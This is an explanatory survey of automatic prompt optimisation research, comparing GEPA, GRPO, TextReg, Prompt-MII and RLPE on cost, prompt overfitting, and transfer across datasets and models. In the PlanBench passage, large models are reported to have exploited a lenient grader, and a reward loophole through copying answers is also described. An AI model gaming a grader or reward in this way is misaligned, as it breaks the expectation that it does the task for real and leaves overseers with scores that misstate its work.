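Each figure depends heavily on a single benchmark. HotpotQA, where GEPA led by 19 points, accounts for more than half of the average lead. On AIME, GRPO won by 38% to 32%. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but used 3,593 in its full search. GRPO finished slightly below the untrained model on IFBench (35.88% against 36.90%), so the factor does not compare how many rollouts the two methods needed to reach the same score. When full budgets are compared, GEPA used about one-sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

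The comparison understates GRPO's rollouts, because its 24,000 exclude periodic validation runs while GEPA's total includes validation. A rollout count also leaves out the computation GRPO needs for weight updates. GEPA's saving is therefore probably real, though typically smaller than the headline figure.

Prompt search can also work with a smaller budget than GEPA's. Dumitrescu and colleagues built a simpler optimiser in which a single model revises one prompt, usually five times, reading up to 15 of the prompt's worst failures before each revision. With GPT-4.1 Mini as both optimiser and task model, it roughly matched GEPA on five of six benchmarks and did slightly worse on the sixth. It used 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts, and the six searches together cost \$17.40 against GEPA's \$64.50.

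None of these comparisons measures transfer to another task, because each method was tested on the same benchmark it learned on. IFBench comes closest because its test requirements are new, and GEPA gained only 1.7 points there.

### Searching on a cheap model, serving on a strong one

In GEPA's usual set-up, the model that will serve users also answers every question during the search. Oved and colleagues gave that work to a cheap model and paid for a strong one only to reflect. They estimate the cost of a search as

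$$C_{\text{search}} \approx (K N_{\text{val}} + 2Ab)\,c(\text{task model}) + A\,c(\text{reflecting model}).$$

The search attempts $A$ rewrites, testing each on $b$ questions before and after the change. It then tests the $K$ rewrites that pass on all $N_{\text{val}}$ validation questions. Each $c$ is the price of one call, but if the system makes several calls per question, as the paper's system does on HotpotQA, $c(\text{task model})$ has to cover them all.

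With $K = 10$, $N_{\text{val}} = 300$, $A = 40$ and $b = 3$, the search calls the task model $10 \times 300 + 2 \times 40 \times 3 = 3{,}240$ times and the reflecting model 40 times. Suppose each answering call uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and each reflection call uses 6,000 and 1,000. At the prices Oved and colleagues used, answering costs \$11.08 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and \$1.30 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Reflection with Claude Sonnet 5 adds \$0.67 to each. The whole search costs \$11.75 with Haiku and \$1.97 with Nano, about a sixth as much. Reflection makes up 6% of the total with Haiku and 34% with Nano.

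They tested this with eleven models on HotpotQA, HoVer, IFBench and LiveBench-Math, a set of competition mathematics problems, and ran each search three times. In 36 of 48 deployments, the prompt from the cheap search did at least as well as one found by searching with the deployment model itself. The cheap search cost 5.6 to 14 times less in the GPT and Claude groups, and 25 to 54 times less in the Gemini group because the expensive Gemini models write long reasoning before every answer. Half of the 48 deployments used prompts found with a Qwen3 8B model on shared internal servers, and the researchers did not count the cost of running it.

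Relative to the directly optimised score, the prompts from the cheap searches scored 2.8% higher on average, and the worst scored 6.12% lower. A fair reading is that the cheap searches find prompts about as good as direct optimisation does. The average is only weak evidence that they find better ones, because it falls just below zero when noisier results get less weight, and only the Qwen group showed a clear advantage on its own.

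The baseline was also at a disadvantage in the main comparison, as a further experiment on IFBench shows. In the baseline, the deployment model was also used for reflection, while the cheap search used a stronger model for that step. The table separates the two roles.

| Task model during the search | Reflecting model | Search cost | Score on Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Haiku 4.5 | \$1.95 | 39.5 |
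| GPT-4.1 Nano | Sonnet 5 | \$3.11 | 54.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | \$22.17 | 47.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | \$28.52 | 56.0 |

The cheaper search, using Sonnet, scores 7.5 points higher than a search in which Haiku does its own reflection. In a fairer comparison, where both searches use Sonnet, the first scores 1.4 points lower but is still cheaper, at about a ninth of the cost.

The scores on Nano did not predict these results. Of the two prompts found using Nano as the answering model, the one from the weaker reflecting model scored 41.2% on Nano and the other scored 40.2%, but their scores on Haiku were 15 points apart.

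All 48 deployments changed the model but kept the task the same. For example, a prompt optimised on HotpotQA questions was tested on other HotpotQA questions. The study is good evidence for optimising prompts on a cheap model when the benchmark stays the same, but it did not test whether a HotpotQA prompt would help with AIME.

### When does a shorter prompt pay for itself?

Serving costs can matter more than any of this, because users pay them on every question. If a one-off expense $C_{\text{once}}$ makes each question cheaper, it pays for itself after

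$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{once}}}{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}}$$

questions. Suppose the payroll company sends 11,000 tokens of example tickets with every new ticket. It could have a model read those examples once and write a 1,000-token instruction to replace them, which would use 12,000 tokens. Each later ticket then needs 10,000 fewer tokens, so $N^* = 12{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 1.2$, and the company is ahead from the second ticket onwards. After 1,000 tickets it has used about 1 million tokens instead of 11 million, leaving aside the tickets themselves and the answers.

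These sizes are realistic. In Xiao and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a 901-token instruction scored an average F1 of 0.433, and the 11,531-token prompt with a hundred examples scored 0.430. The calculation assumes that the two prompts perform about equally well, as they did here. With Qwen2.5 7B, the hundred examples scored 0.482 and the best instructions 0.441, so the shorter prompt would have been somewhat less accurate. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training the model that writes the instruction, which belongs in $C_{\text{source}}$.

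Caching reduces the savings from short prompts. Many providers can store the unchanging start of a prompt and charge less to read it again. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price to read a cached token. If both of the payroll company's prompts are already in the cache, the instruction saves the equivalent of 1,000 full-price tokens per ticket, and the break-even point moves from 1.2 tickets to 12. But the standard cache lasts five minutes, so a company that receives one ticket an hour would pay close to full price unless it bought the one-hour cache.

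By the same formula, a cheap search can cost more overall if the prompt it finds is more expensive to serve. Oved and colleagues' cheap searches tended to produce longer prompts, by a median factor of 1.29. On IFBench with Haiku, the cheap search saved \$14.00, but the higher price per question cancelled this after about 24,000 questions. On LiveBench-Math with Haiku, this took 4,408 questions, less than a week for a service that handles 1,000 a day. In four of the twelve cases, including all three on HoVer, the cheaply found prompt cost no more to serve, so the saving was never lost.

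*HERO* (2026) reports that the prompt optimiser ACE produced final prompts of 17,000 to 53,000 tokens, at least eight times as long as those of the other methods tested.

A prompt affects serving cost through both its own length and how much the model writes in response. On LiveBench-Math with Haiku, the cheaply found prompt was shorter than the directly optimised one but led to answers about 810 tokens longer. A prompt can also shorten answers, as in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), where GEPA found a prompt instructing a DeepSeek model to give only the final answer after its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, while accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

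## Does a prompt optimised on one dataset still help on another?

Oved and colleagues changed the model but kept the same benchmark. Changing the dataset is a harder test, because optimisation may have filled the prompt with advice that suits only the source dataset. In the largest comparison so far, prompts from two ordinary optimisers lowered performance more often than they raised it, even on harder versions of the same puzzles. On an unrelated task, such prompts can fail completely.

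### How a prompt overfits

When an optimiser revises a prompt after a few failed questions, the easiest revision is often a rule about those questions. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with APO, an early prompt optimiser, on a small entailment dataset called CB. The seed prompt asked the model to choose between contradiction, neutral and entailment, and scored 89.3%. The first revision added mostly general advice, such as checking the premise for negation and uncertain language, and scored 94.6%. Later revisions added finer rules, including one that treats a question like "Wasn't X agreed?" as a statement that X is true, and the score fell to 92.9% and then 91.1%. The test set has only 56 questions, so the fall amounts to two answers, but the prompts clearly show a growing list of special cases.

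Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this failure prompt distributional overfitting. The prompt gets better on the source's training examples while the gap between source and target widens. They illustrate it with two rules for counting problems. A broad rule, to list each item one by one before giving the total, helps with any counting question. A narrow rule, to count tomatoes as vegetables rather than fruits, helps only with questions about tomatoes.

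Their measure of the problem multiplies the length of a prompt by the narrowness of its rules:

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot \left(1 - \bar{s}(p)\right).$$

Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope, which runs from 0 to 1, is its average relevance to inputs that pose the same underlying task but may differ in wording, size or difficulty. A 40-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 4. If an optimiser expands it to 350 tokens and the average scope falls to 0.4, the inefficiency rises more than fiftyfold to 210, although the prompt is only about nine times as long.

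Fu and colleagues don't compute this number. They can count tokens but can't measure how relevant a rule is to every future input, so their method only asks a language model whether an edit has made the prompt narrower. The measure also assumes that the task stays the same. "Reply with a single letter" has perfect scope on a multiple-choice source but would fail on a target that requires a number.

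Irrelevant text in a prompt can do real damage, even though a model could in principle ignore a rule about tomatoes when the question contains none. *GEPA* demonstrates this by running its prompt search in reverse, to find additions that lower the score. The search mixed facts about honey and sleeping dolphins into an otherwise complete instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Because the search was designed to find harmful additions, this result is closer to a worst case than to the usual effect of a stray rule.

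### From three objects to seven

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on three datasets. Logical Deduction gives clues about the order of three objects and asks a question about the arrangement. Tracking Shuffled Objects states who has which of three objects, lists a series of swaps and asks where one of the objects ended up. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. They then tested the puzzle prompts on the five- and seven-object versions of the puzzles, and the GSM8K prompts on SVAMP and MultiArith, two other sets of arithmetic word problems.

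During the search, Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the revisions. Each search had 12 steps, with three training questions per step. The researchers ran every search with four random seeds and tested all the resulting prompts on four other small models.

They compared their own method, TextReg, with two existing optimisers. TextGrad revises the prompt using written criticism of the latest answers, and REVOLVE also uses changes in the answers over earlier steps. The baseline was a fixed prompt with the instruction to think step by step. The seed prompts contained the same instruction, so a method's lead over this baseline is close to its transfer gain. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

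| Target | Plain step-by-step prompt (%) | TextGrad (%) | REVOLVE (%) | TextReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Logical Deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

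Results for single models vary far more than these averages. On Phi-3.5 Mini, the REVOLVE prompts scored below plain prompting on all six targets, by as much as 13.6 points on five-object deduction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the TextGrad prompts beat plain prompting by 10.9 points on five-object tracking and by 18.2 on seven-object tracking. Across all 24 combinations of model and target, the TextGrad prompts beat plain prompting in 7 and fell below it in 14. The REVOLVE prompts beat it in 10 and fell below it in 12, so borrowing a prompt from either method without testing it on the target would have helped less than half the time.

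Tracking may have benefited most because, unlike Logical Deduction, it has a simple procedure that works for any number of objects, which is to write down who has what after every swap. A prompt that spells this out for three objects is just as useful for seven.

Scores on the source tasks did not predict the harm on harder versions. With Qwen2.5 7B answering, the seed prompt scored 91.0% on three-object deduction and 84.5% on three-object tracking. TextGrad raised these scores to 92.2% and 89.8%, the best of the three optimisers on both tasks, but it had the lowest average of the three on all four harder versions.

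Its prompts also kept growing, from 41 tokens at the start to 351 after 12 steps. Fu and colleagues tested the intermediate prompts on the seven-object puzzles with two of the models. Accuracy was 42.0% at the start, 43.2% after nine steps and 39.8% after 12, so the last 62 tokens seem to have lowered accuracy. Shi and colleagues saw a related pattern on a question-classification dataset, where optimisers that revise prompts based on errors made most of their progress in the first two or three steps.

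### Keeping the rules broad

In machine learning, regularisation discourages a model from becoming more complex than its data justify. TextReg applies this idea to the wording of a prompt. Before each revision, GPT-4o discards proposed corrections that concern only style or that depend on particular names, numbers or rare cases, and rewrites the rest as short general rules. It also keeps a list of accepted rules and how often each has come up, because a correction that recurs across different questions is more likely to be general. By the end of a search, the list held about 27 rules, and 79% of accepted corrections matched a rule already on it.

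After each revision, the method compares the new prompt with the old one. The next revision comes with an instruction to merge and shorten if the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and to generalise the rules if they look narrower. Correcting the error takes priority over keeping the prompt short and general.

The final prompts averaged 160 tokens and scored 47.0% in the test of intermediate prompts, against 39.8% for TextGrad. Shorter prompts explain only part of this difference. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter still, at 131 tokens, but scored 43.9%. When Fu and colleagues added a simple length penalty to TextGrad, its average rose by 5 points on five-object deduction but by only about 1 on tracking.

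TextReg's headline gains are 11.8 points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE. Both come from Logical Deduction on Phi-3.5, where the rival methods' prompts scored well below plain prompting. TextReg scored 57.9% against 57.0% for plain prompting in the TextGrad comparison, and 55.2% against 50.5% in the REVOLVE comparison, so most of each headline gain comes from avoiding the harm the rival prompts did. Averaged over the models, TextReg beat plain prompting by about 12 points on tracking and about 2 on deduction, but gained nothing on arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. The more useful finding is that it fell below plain prompting in only 2 of the 24 combinations.

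TextReg also made more calls to GPT-4o than TextGrad, 174 per search compared with 84, and cost \$0.98 instead of \$0.63. To test whether the extra calls explained the results, Fu and colleagues let TextGrad draft eight revisions at each step and pick one, for a total of 180 calls. This reduced TextReg's average lead on the four puzzle targets from 7.0 points to 2.3, so choosing among more drafts closed about two-thirds of the gap.

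Another weakness of the main comparison is that the model changed along with the dataset. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the seven-object tracking test with the same model for both the search and the final use. On Llama 3 8B, plain prompting scored 36.5%. The TextGrad prompts scored 38.0% when the search had used Qwen2.5 7B, and 47.6% when it had used Llama 3 8B itself. On Phi-3.5, the REVOLVE prompts went from 1.4 points below plain prompting to 1.8 above it. The change of model, rather than the extra objects, therefore probably caused some of the harm in the main results. TextReg stayed ahead in both cases, but its lead over TextGrad on Llama 3 8B fell from 10.3 points to 3.2.

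All six targets also closely resemble their sources. The five- and seven-object puzzles are harder variants, and SVAMP and MultiArith are new datasets for the same task. Each target has the same type of question and form of answer as its source.

### The same task in other chat rooms

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) tests a change of domain more cleanly. The task is to separate overlapping conversations in a group chat by deciding whether each message starts a new conversation or continues an earlier one. Takada and colleagues adapted GEPA to this task and ran it on technical chats about Ubuntu, an operating system, with Qwen3.5 9B as the task model. They then used the optimised prompts with the same model on chats about other topics and on technical chats from Slack, a workplace messaging service.

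They tried four ways of posing the question and, for each, optimised the instruction, the layout of the chat, or both. The results were mixed, but one setup had the highest score on all three datasets. It changed only the layout, adding a list of participants and marking the later messages that the model could see but not choose. The score is an average of seven measures of how well the predicted conversations match the real ones, and this setup scored 68.7 on the Ubuntu chats, 67.9 on the other topics and 66.9 on Slack.

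Optimisation helped much less than the steadiness of those scores suggests. An unoptimised seed prompt that posed the question in the simplest way, by asking the model to name the earlier message that each new one answers, scored 66.8 on the other topics and 63.6 on Slack. The best optimised setup was only 1.1 points ahead on the other topics and 3.3 on Slack, although each search was allowed up to 100,000 model calls. Some of the other optimised prompts scored below their own seeds.

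Takada and colleagues ran each search only once, so another run might rank the setups differently. Still, it makes sense that a layout would still help when the topic changes. A list of participants is as useful in a chat about cooking as in one about Ubuntu, whereas the optimised instructions had come to include many detailed rules and examples.

### From chess puzzles to chess games

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks within one domain by optimising prompts on chess puzzles and then having the models use them to play chess. In both tasks, the model receives a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, and replies with one move. But a puzzle contains a hidden tactic, and only the reference solution, which can take up to five moves, counts as correct.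 In an ordinary opening position there is often nothing to win, and several moves may be equally good.

The researchers ran six optimisers on eight models and scored the prompts on 559 test puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Three of these four models then played from ten starting positions, three times each, for up to ten moves per game. Their opponent was Stockfish, a very strong chess program, which also measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. (Lesort and colleagues call this quantity regret, but it has nothing to do with target regret.)

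| Model | Puzzles solved, before and after (%) | Mean loss per move (centipawns) | Median loss per move (centipawns) | Games ending in checkmate against the model, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 → 33.9 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 → 16.3 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 → 10.4 | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

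None of the reductions in mean loss was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, even a real reduction would have been very hard to detect, because missing a checkmate can count as a loss of 200,000 centipawns. A handful of blunders therefore determines the mean, which varied by hundreds or thousands of centipawns between runs. The medians and the checkmates both improved, but 30 games per prompt are too few to rule out chance.

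The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite are more informative, because it had the largest gain on puzzles and its game results varied much less. It solved 29% more puzzles than before, but its mean loss fell by only 3.4 centipawns (about a thirtieth of a pawn), which is within the variation between runs. It also attempted 10 illegal moves, up from 5.

The contents of its prompts may explain why. On average, 78% of the text consisted of worked examples, all of them puzzles, and the rest was advice about chess. Looking for a check, a capture or a threat helps in a puzzle, but a player who expects a winning move in every position will often go wrong in a quiet opening. Because the examples came from the source dataset, this was not few-shot use on the target. Games with a few good opening moves in the prompt might have gone differently.

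### Prompts on unrelated tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, mainly study prompt search in which a language model compares two candidates instead of scoring each one, but they also tested optimised prompts on other benchmarks. A prompt optimised on HotpotQA scored 10.0% on HoVer. One optimised on PUPA, which tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without passing on private details, scored 0.0% on HoVer. Most prompts optimised on HoVer itself scored between 50% and 60%, at least 40 points higher than either transferred prompt.

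The HotpotQA prompt's failure is the more surprising of the two, because both benchmarks involve finding several Wikipedia articles. The likely cause is that optimised prompts describe their own benchmark in detail. The HotpotQA prompt in *GEPA*, for example, names the two fields the model will receive and the one it must produce. A model that follows such instructions on another benchmark will do the wrong task. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers failed in much the same way when they wrote labels instead of summaries, but a user can undo the prompt's effect by deleting it.

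Prompts seem to transfer better between tasks that share an environment. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring et al., 2026) tested transfer among five tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world in which an agent follows written missions. The tasks range from walking to an object to placing one object next to another. Prompts optimised on the complex tasks transferred best, and those optimised on the door-opening task transferred poorly. This would make sense if the prompts record skills. An agent that has to put a ball next to a box must find the ball, walk to it, pick it up and carry it, and the simpler missions need some of the same steps. Opening a door uses fewer of them.

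Anyone who can choose the source therefore has a reason to optimise on the most demanding task in a family, provided that the agent can sometimes succeed at it. The searches in BabyAI met that condition even on the object-placing task, where a standard agent never succeeded without optimisation and the optimised system succeeded in up to 72.5% of episodes.

### The same prompt on a different model

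A prompt optimised for one model may not suit another, even on the same dataset. Lesort and colleagues tried the best puzzle prompts from seven models on other models, and of 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 did not change. The prompt found with Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven others, whereas the one from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite hurt five of seven despite a large gain on its own model. The results in *GEPA* are more favourable. Prompts found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by 9.00 points, against 12.19 for direct optimisation, though HotpotQA alone accounted for about half of the transferred gain. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. Prompts from three other models beat a TextGrad prompt optimised on the target model by 1.2 to 2.8 points,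 but did worse than the paper's own method run directly on that model. Shi and colleagues found a steeper decline with GRACE, an optimiser that compresses the prompt whenever progress stalls. On five reasoning tasks it gained 16.7 points with DeepSeek-V3, but the same prompts gained 7.2 on Llama 3.3 70B and 5.9 on GPT-4.1, where direct optimisation would have added another 13.6. The kind of text that transfers across models may also differ from the kind that transfers across domains. Takada and colleagues' optimised layouts included the best setup for new chats, but most of them scored below the seed on Gemma 4 12B, while every rewritten instruction scored above it.

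## Can a model trained to write prompts do so for a benchmark it has never seen?

A prompt optimised for HotpotQA fails on HoVer because it describes HotpotQA. Several research groups have instead tried to transfer the more general skill of writing such prompts. They train a model once to write prompts, then have it write a new one for each target. In the earlier formula, this raises the shared term $C_{\text{source}}$ to lower $C_{\text{adapt}}$ for each target.

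Models trained to write prompts generally beat their untrained versions on unseen data. Whether they also beat a new prompt search run on the target benchmark depends mostly on the resources available to that search. None of these tests is purely zero-shot, because the model receives solved examples from the target benchmark before writing a prompt, even if the prompt itself contains none.

### Training a writer on 3,430 datasets

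Prompt-MII is Xiao and colleagues' policy for writing text classification prompts. They kept 3,811 of more than 7,000 public datasets, using 3,430 for training and holding out the other 381. They trained two versions, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen2.5 7B.

In each round of training, the writer produces five alternative instructions for a dataset from its label names and some examples. The reward for each instruction is the macro-F1 that a frozen copy of the model achieves with it on 20 other examples. Macro-F1 is the F1 score calculated for each label and then averaged, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. GRPO, the same RL algorithm that lost to GEPA in the rollout comparison, then judges each instruction against its group:

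$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} R_j.$$

Suppose the five instructions score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The average is 0.50, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Subtracting the average matters because datasets vary widely in difficulty. A score of 0.50 might be excellent on a dataset with thirty labels but poor on one with two.

The software adds a line listing the permitted labels to every instruction, including those from competing methods, so the prompt-writing model gets no credit for explaining the output format.

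Xiao and colleagues tested on 90 of the held-back datasets. Each has its own labels, so it is a new task for the model that classifies the texts. The model that writes the prompts, though, always has to explain a set of labels, so for that model the test is closer to a new dataset for a familiar task. A few near-copies may also have ended up on both sides of the random split, since two of the datasets first picked for the test turned out to be versions of one another.

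The table gives average macro-F1. With only the list of labels and no examples or guidance, Llama scored 0.253 and Qwen 0.303.

| Target examples | Llama, examples in prompt | Llama, untrained writer | Llama, trained writer | Qwen, examples in prompt | Qwen, untrained writer | Qwen, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.316 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.369 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.390 | 0.434 |
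| 20 | 0.406 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.383 | 0.441 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.354 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.387 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.336 | 0.405 | 0.482 | 0.371 | 0.424 |

Training helped at every size and on both models. With Llama, an instruction written from 20 examples did as well as 100 examples in the prompt and was less than a tenth as long. But plain few-shot prompting overtook the trained prompt-writing model at 50 examples, and at 100 its lead was statistically significant on both models. For someone with a hundred labelled examples who cares only about accuracy, putting them in the prompt is the better choice.

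The instructions are best when written from 20 examples and get worse with more, probably in part because of how the writer was trained. Every training dataset supplied a set of five examples, but only a tenth supplied a set of 50 and none a set of 100. The writer's input was also limited to about 4,000 tokens during training. The writer's size seems to matter too. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained to write prompts, writing for the small Qwen, scored 0.386 with five examples and 0.465 with 100. The higher score beats the trained 7-billion-parameter writer, but not few-shot prompting. With Llama, however, the trained 8-billion-parameter writer beat an untrained 405-billion-parameter one at every number of examples.

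Training changed the prompts written for a dataset of Reddit posts whose labels, 0, 1, 2 and 3, don't indicate what they mean. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama scored an F1 of 0.026. The untrained prompt-writing model guessed a meaning for each number and recommended attention to "the tone and language used". The trained model gave specific criteria and keywords for each label, and its prompt scored higher than both the ten-example prompt and the untrained model's prompt.

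### One call against 150 or 2,000

Xiao and colleagues also compared Prompt-MII with APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), an older method that wrote 90 candidate prompts and tested each on 20 examples, using about 2,000 calls per dataset. With 50 target examples, Prompt-MII scored 0.416 on Llama, GEPA 0.296 and APE 0.278. On Qwen, Prompt-MII scored 0.432, GEPA 0.346 and APE 0.358.

Training accounts for only part of that lead. The untrained writer also beat GEPA in all four comparisons, by between a third and a half of the trained writer's margin. Starting with all the examples at once and a request to explain the labels apparently worked better than starting with a bare prompt and revising it. APE with 100 examples also did better when that request was added, rising from 0.356 to 0.384 on Qwen.

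The call counts exclude training, which took about 48 hours on eight H100 chips for each model. The settings in the paper imply about 8 million labelling calls during training, from some 5,500 sets of examples, five instructions per set, 20 labels per instruction and 15 passes through the data. If a group trained its own prompt writer and counted these calls, it would have to use the model on roughly 55,000 datasets before it averaged fewer calls per dataset than GEPA, and on about 4,000 before it averaged fewer than APE. Xiao and colleagues have released their trained models, so other users can skip the training unless they need a prompt writer for a different kind of task.

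### Learning from a model's mistakes

*RLPE* describes a prompt writer that sees the task model's errors as well as the correct answers, while a list of labelled examples would show it only the answers. The writer, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model called the advisor, reads ten attempts by the task model, gpt-oss-20b. Each attempt includes the question, the task model's reasoning, its reply, the verdict and the correct answer. The advisor then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark.

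During training, the task model tries the same ten questions again with the new prompt, and the reward is the share it gets right. A prompt in the wrong format gets a reward of −0.1. GRPO compares eight prompts at a time. A full run produces 12,800 prompts, so the task model generates at least 128,000 answers. A full run took 9 to 14 hours on five B200 chips.

This reward has a loophole that Prompt-MII's does not. The advisor has just read the correct answers to the questions that determine its reward, so it could earn points by copying them into the prompt. Copying cannot explain the published scores, which come from separate test questions, but it may have made training less efficient.

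The researchers trained a separate advisor for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (logic puzzles), BBEH (hard reasoning problems) and PlanBench (planning how to stack blocks). On test questions from its own benchmark, each advisor's prompts improved on the baseline prompt by more than twice as much as the untrained model's prompts did. On Enigmata, the trained advisor's prompts scored 0.516 on average, against 0.448 for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger OpenAI model that saw the same attempts. The trained advisors also beat GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and BBEH, but not on PlanBench.

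PlanBench became an unplanned test of transfer. The researchers trained the advisor on a version that accepts any valid plan, then found that the large models had exploited this by telling the task model to unstack everything and rebuild from scratch. They switched the final test to a version that accepts only the shortest plan. The trained advisor's score fell by 15.9 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's by 23.0 and Claude Opus 5's by 20.3, even though each wrote new prompts for the stricter version.

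The advisors could also revise existing prompts without having been trained to do so. When given weak prompts that the untrained model had written for Enigmata, the trained advisor improved the score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised prompts still scored slightly lower than those the advisor wrote from scratch (about 0.50 against 0.516), so the starting prompts had not helped.

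### A third of the gain on JustLogic

The test of transfer was JustLogic, a benchmark that none of the advisors had trained on. Each question gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. The advisors again saw ten attempts and a description of the task and of how the grader reads answers. GEPA and TextGrad, by contrast, searched for prompts on JustLogic itself.

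The last column divides each method's gain over the baseline prompt by GEPA's gain, which was $0.655 - 0.484 = 0.171$.

| Source of the prompt | Accuracy | Share of GEPA's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 0.484 | 0% |
| Untrained 9B advisor | 0.500 | 9% |
| Advisor trained on BBEH | 0.530 | 27% |
| Advisor trained on PlanBench | 0.541 | 33% |
| Advisor trained on Enigmata | 0.544 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.554 | 41% |
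| TextGrad, run on JustLogic | 0.584 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.596 | 65% |
| GEPA, run on JustLogic | 0.655 | 100% |

The transferred skill therefore recovers 27% to 35% of the gain from a full search, and the target regret is 11 to 12.5 points. Some of that recovered gain was present before training. Training added 3.0 to 4.4 points, and the smallest increase, for the advisor trained on BBEH, is less than twice its standard error.

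Still, the advisor needed only ten solved questions, whereas GEPA had 5,390. For someone who has ten examples and can't get more, 0.54 may be the more relevant figure. But GPT-5.6 Sol also saw only ten attempts, had no special training, and recovered 65% of GEPA's gain. Since a prompt is written only once, the higher price of a large model hardly matters. On an unfamiliar benchmark, asking the strongest available model to write the prompt is probably better than using a small advisor trained elsewhere.

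Small models trained to write prompts have compared better with large models when the test resembles the training. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to revise "skills", short written procedures for agents that use software tools. On new tasks from BFCL, one of the two benchmarks used in training, agents had a success rate of 76.6% with its skills, compared with 75.3% with skills written by GPT-5.5 and 66.6% with the same small model's skills before training. This matches the pattern on Enigmata, and it doesn't show what would happen with unfamiliar tools.

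The advisors may mostly have learned to make the task model reason more, which would explain why three of them, trained on very different problems, finished within 1.4 points of each other. One prompt from the BBEH training run tells the model not to guess, to write out every step, and to check its work before giving a final answer. That advice suits JustLogic as well as BBEH. The task model was also running at its lowest reasoning setting, and the researchers had deliberately chosen benchmarks on which more reasoning helps.

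### Writing for an unfamiliar model

The advisor trained on Enigmata also wrote prompts for five task models it had not trained with, on the same benchmark and after seeing ten attempts by each model. Average scores rose by 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the original task model, but by only 1.2 for GPT-5 Nano. They fell by 1.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B.

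The best of ten prompts improved GPT-5 Nano by 8.5 points and Gemma by 2.8, but the researchers identified the best prompt from its test score. A user would have to try all ten on labelled questions to find it, and so would still have to do some of the searching that the advisor was supposed to replace.

Prompt-MII shows a similar dependence on the answering model, but mostly in one direction. With 20 examples, the writer trained with Llama scored 0.438 when Qwen followed its instructions, almost the same as the writer trained with Qwen. The Qwen-trained writer scored only 0.353 when Llama followed its instructions, compared with 0.433 for the Llama-trained writer. With 50 or 100 examples, the Qwen-trained writer did worse on Llama than Llama's untrained writer. These models evidently learn, in part, how to write instructions for one particular answering model.

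### Why GEPA loses in one study and wins in the other

GEPA trails the trained writer by 0.077 to 0.120 in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but leads the trained advisors by 0.111 to 0.125 on JustLogic. The GEPA searches in these two comparisons had very different resources.

| | Prompt-MII's 90 datasets | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reflects on failures for GEPA | A small model of 7 or 8 billion parameters | GPT-5.6 Sol |
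| Target questions available to GEPA | 50 or 100 | 5,390 |
| Search budget | 150 scored answers | GEPA's highest preset |
| Target examples the trained writer saw | The same 50 or 100 | 10 |
| What the prompt has to convey | What each dataset's labels mean | How to reason carefully from premises |

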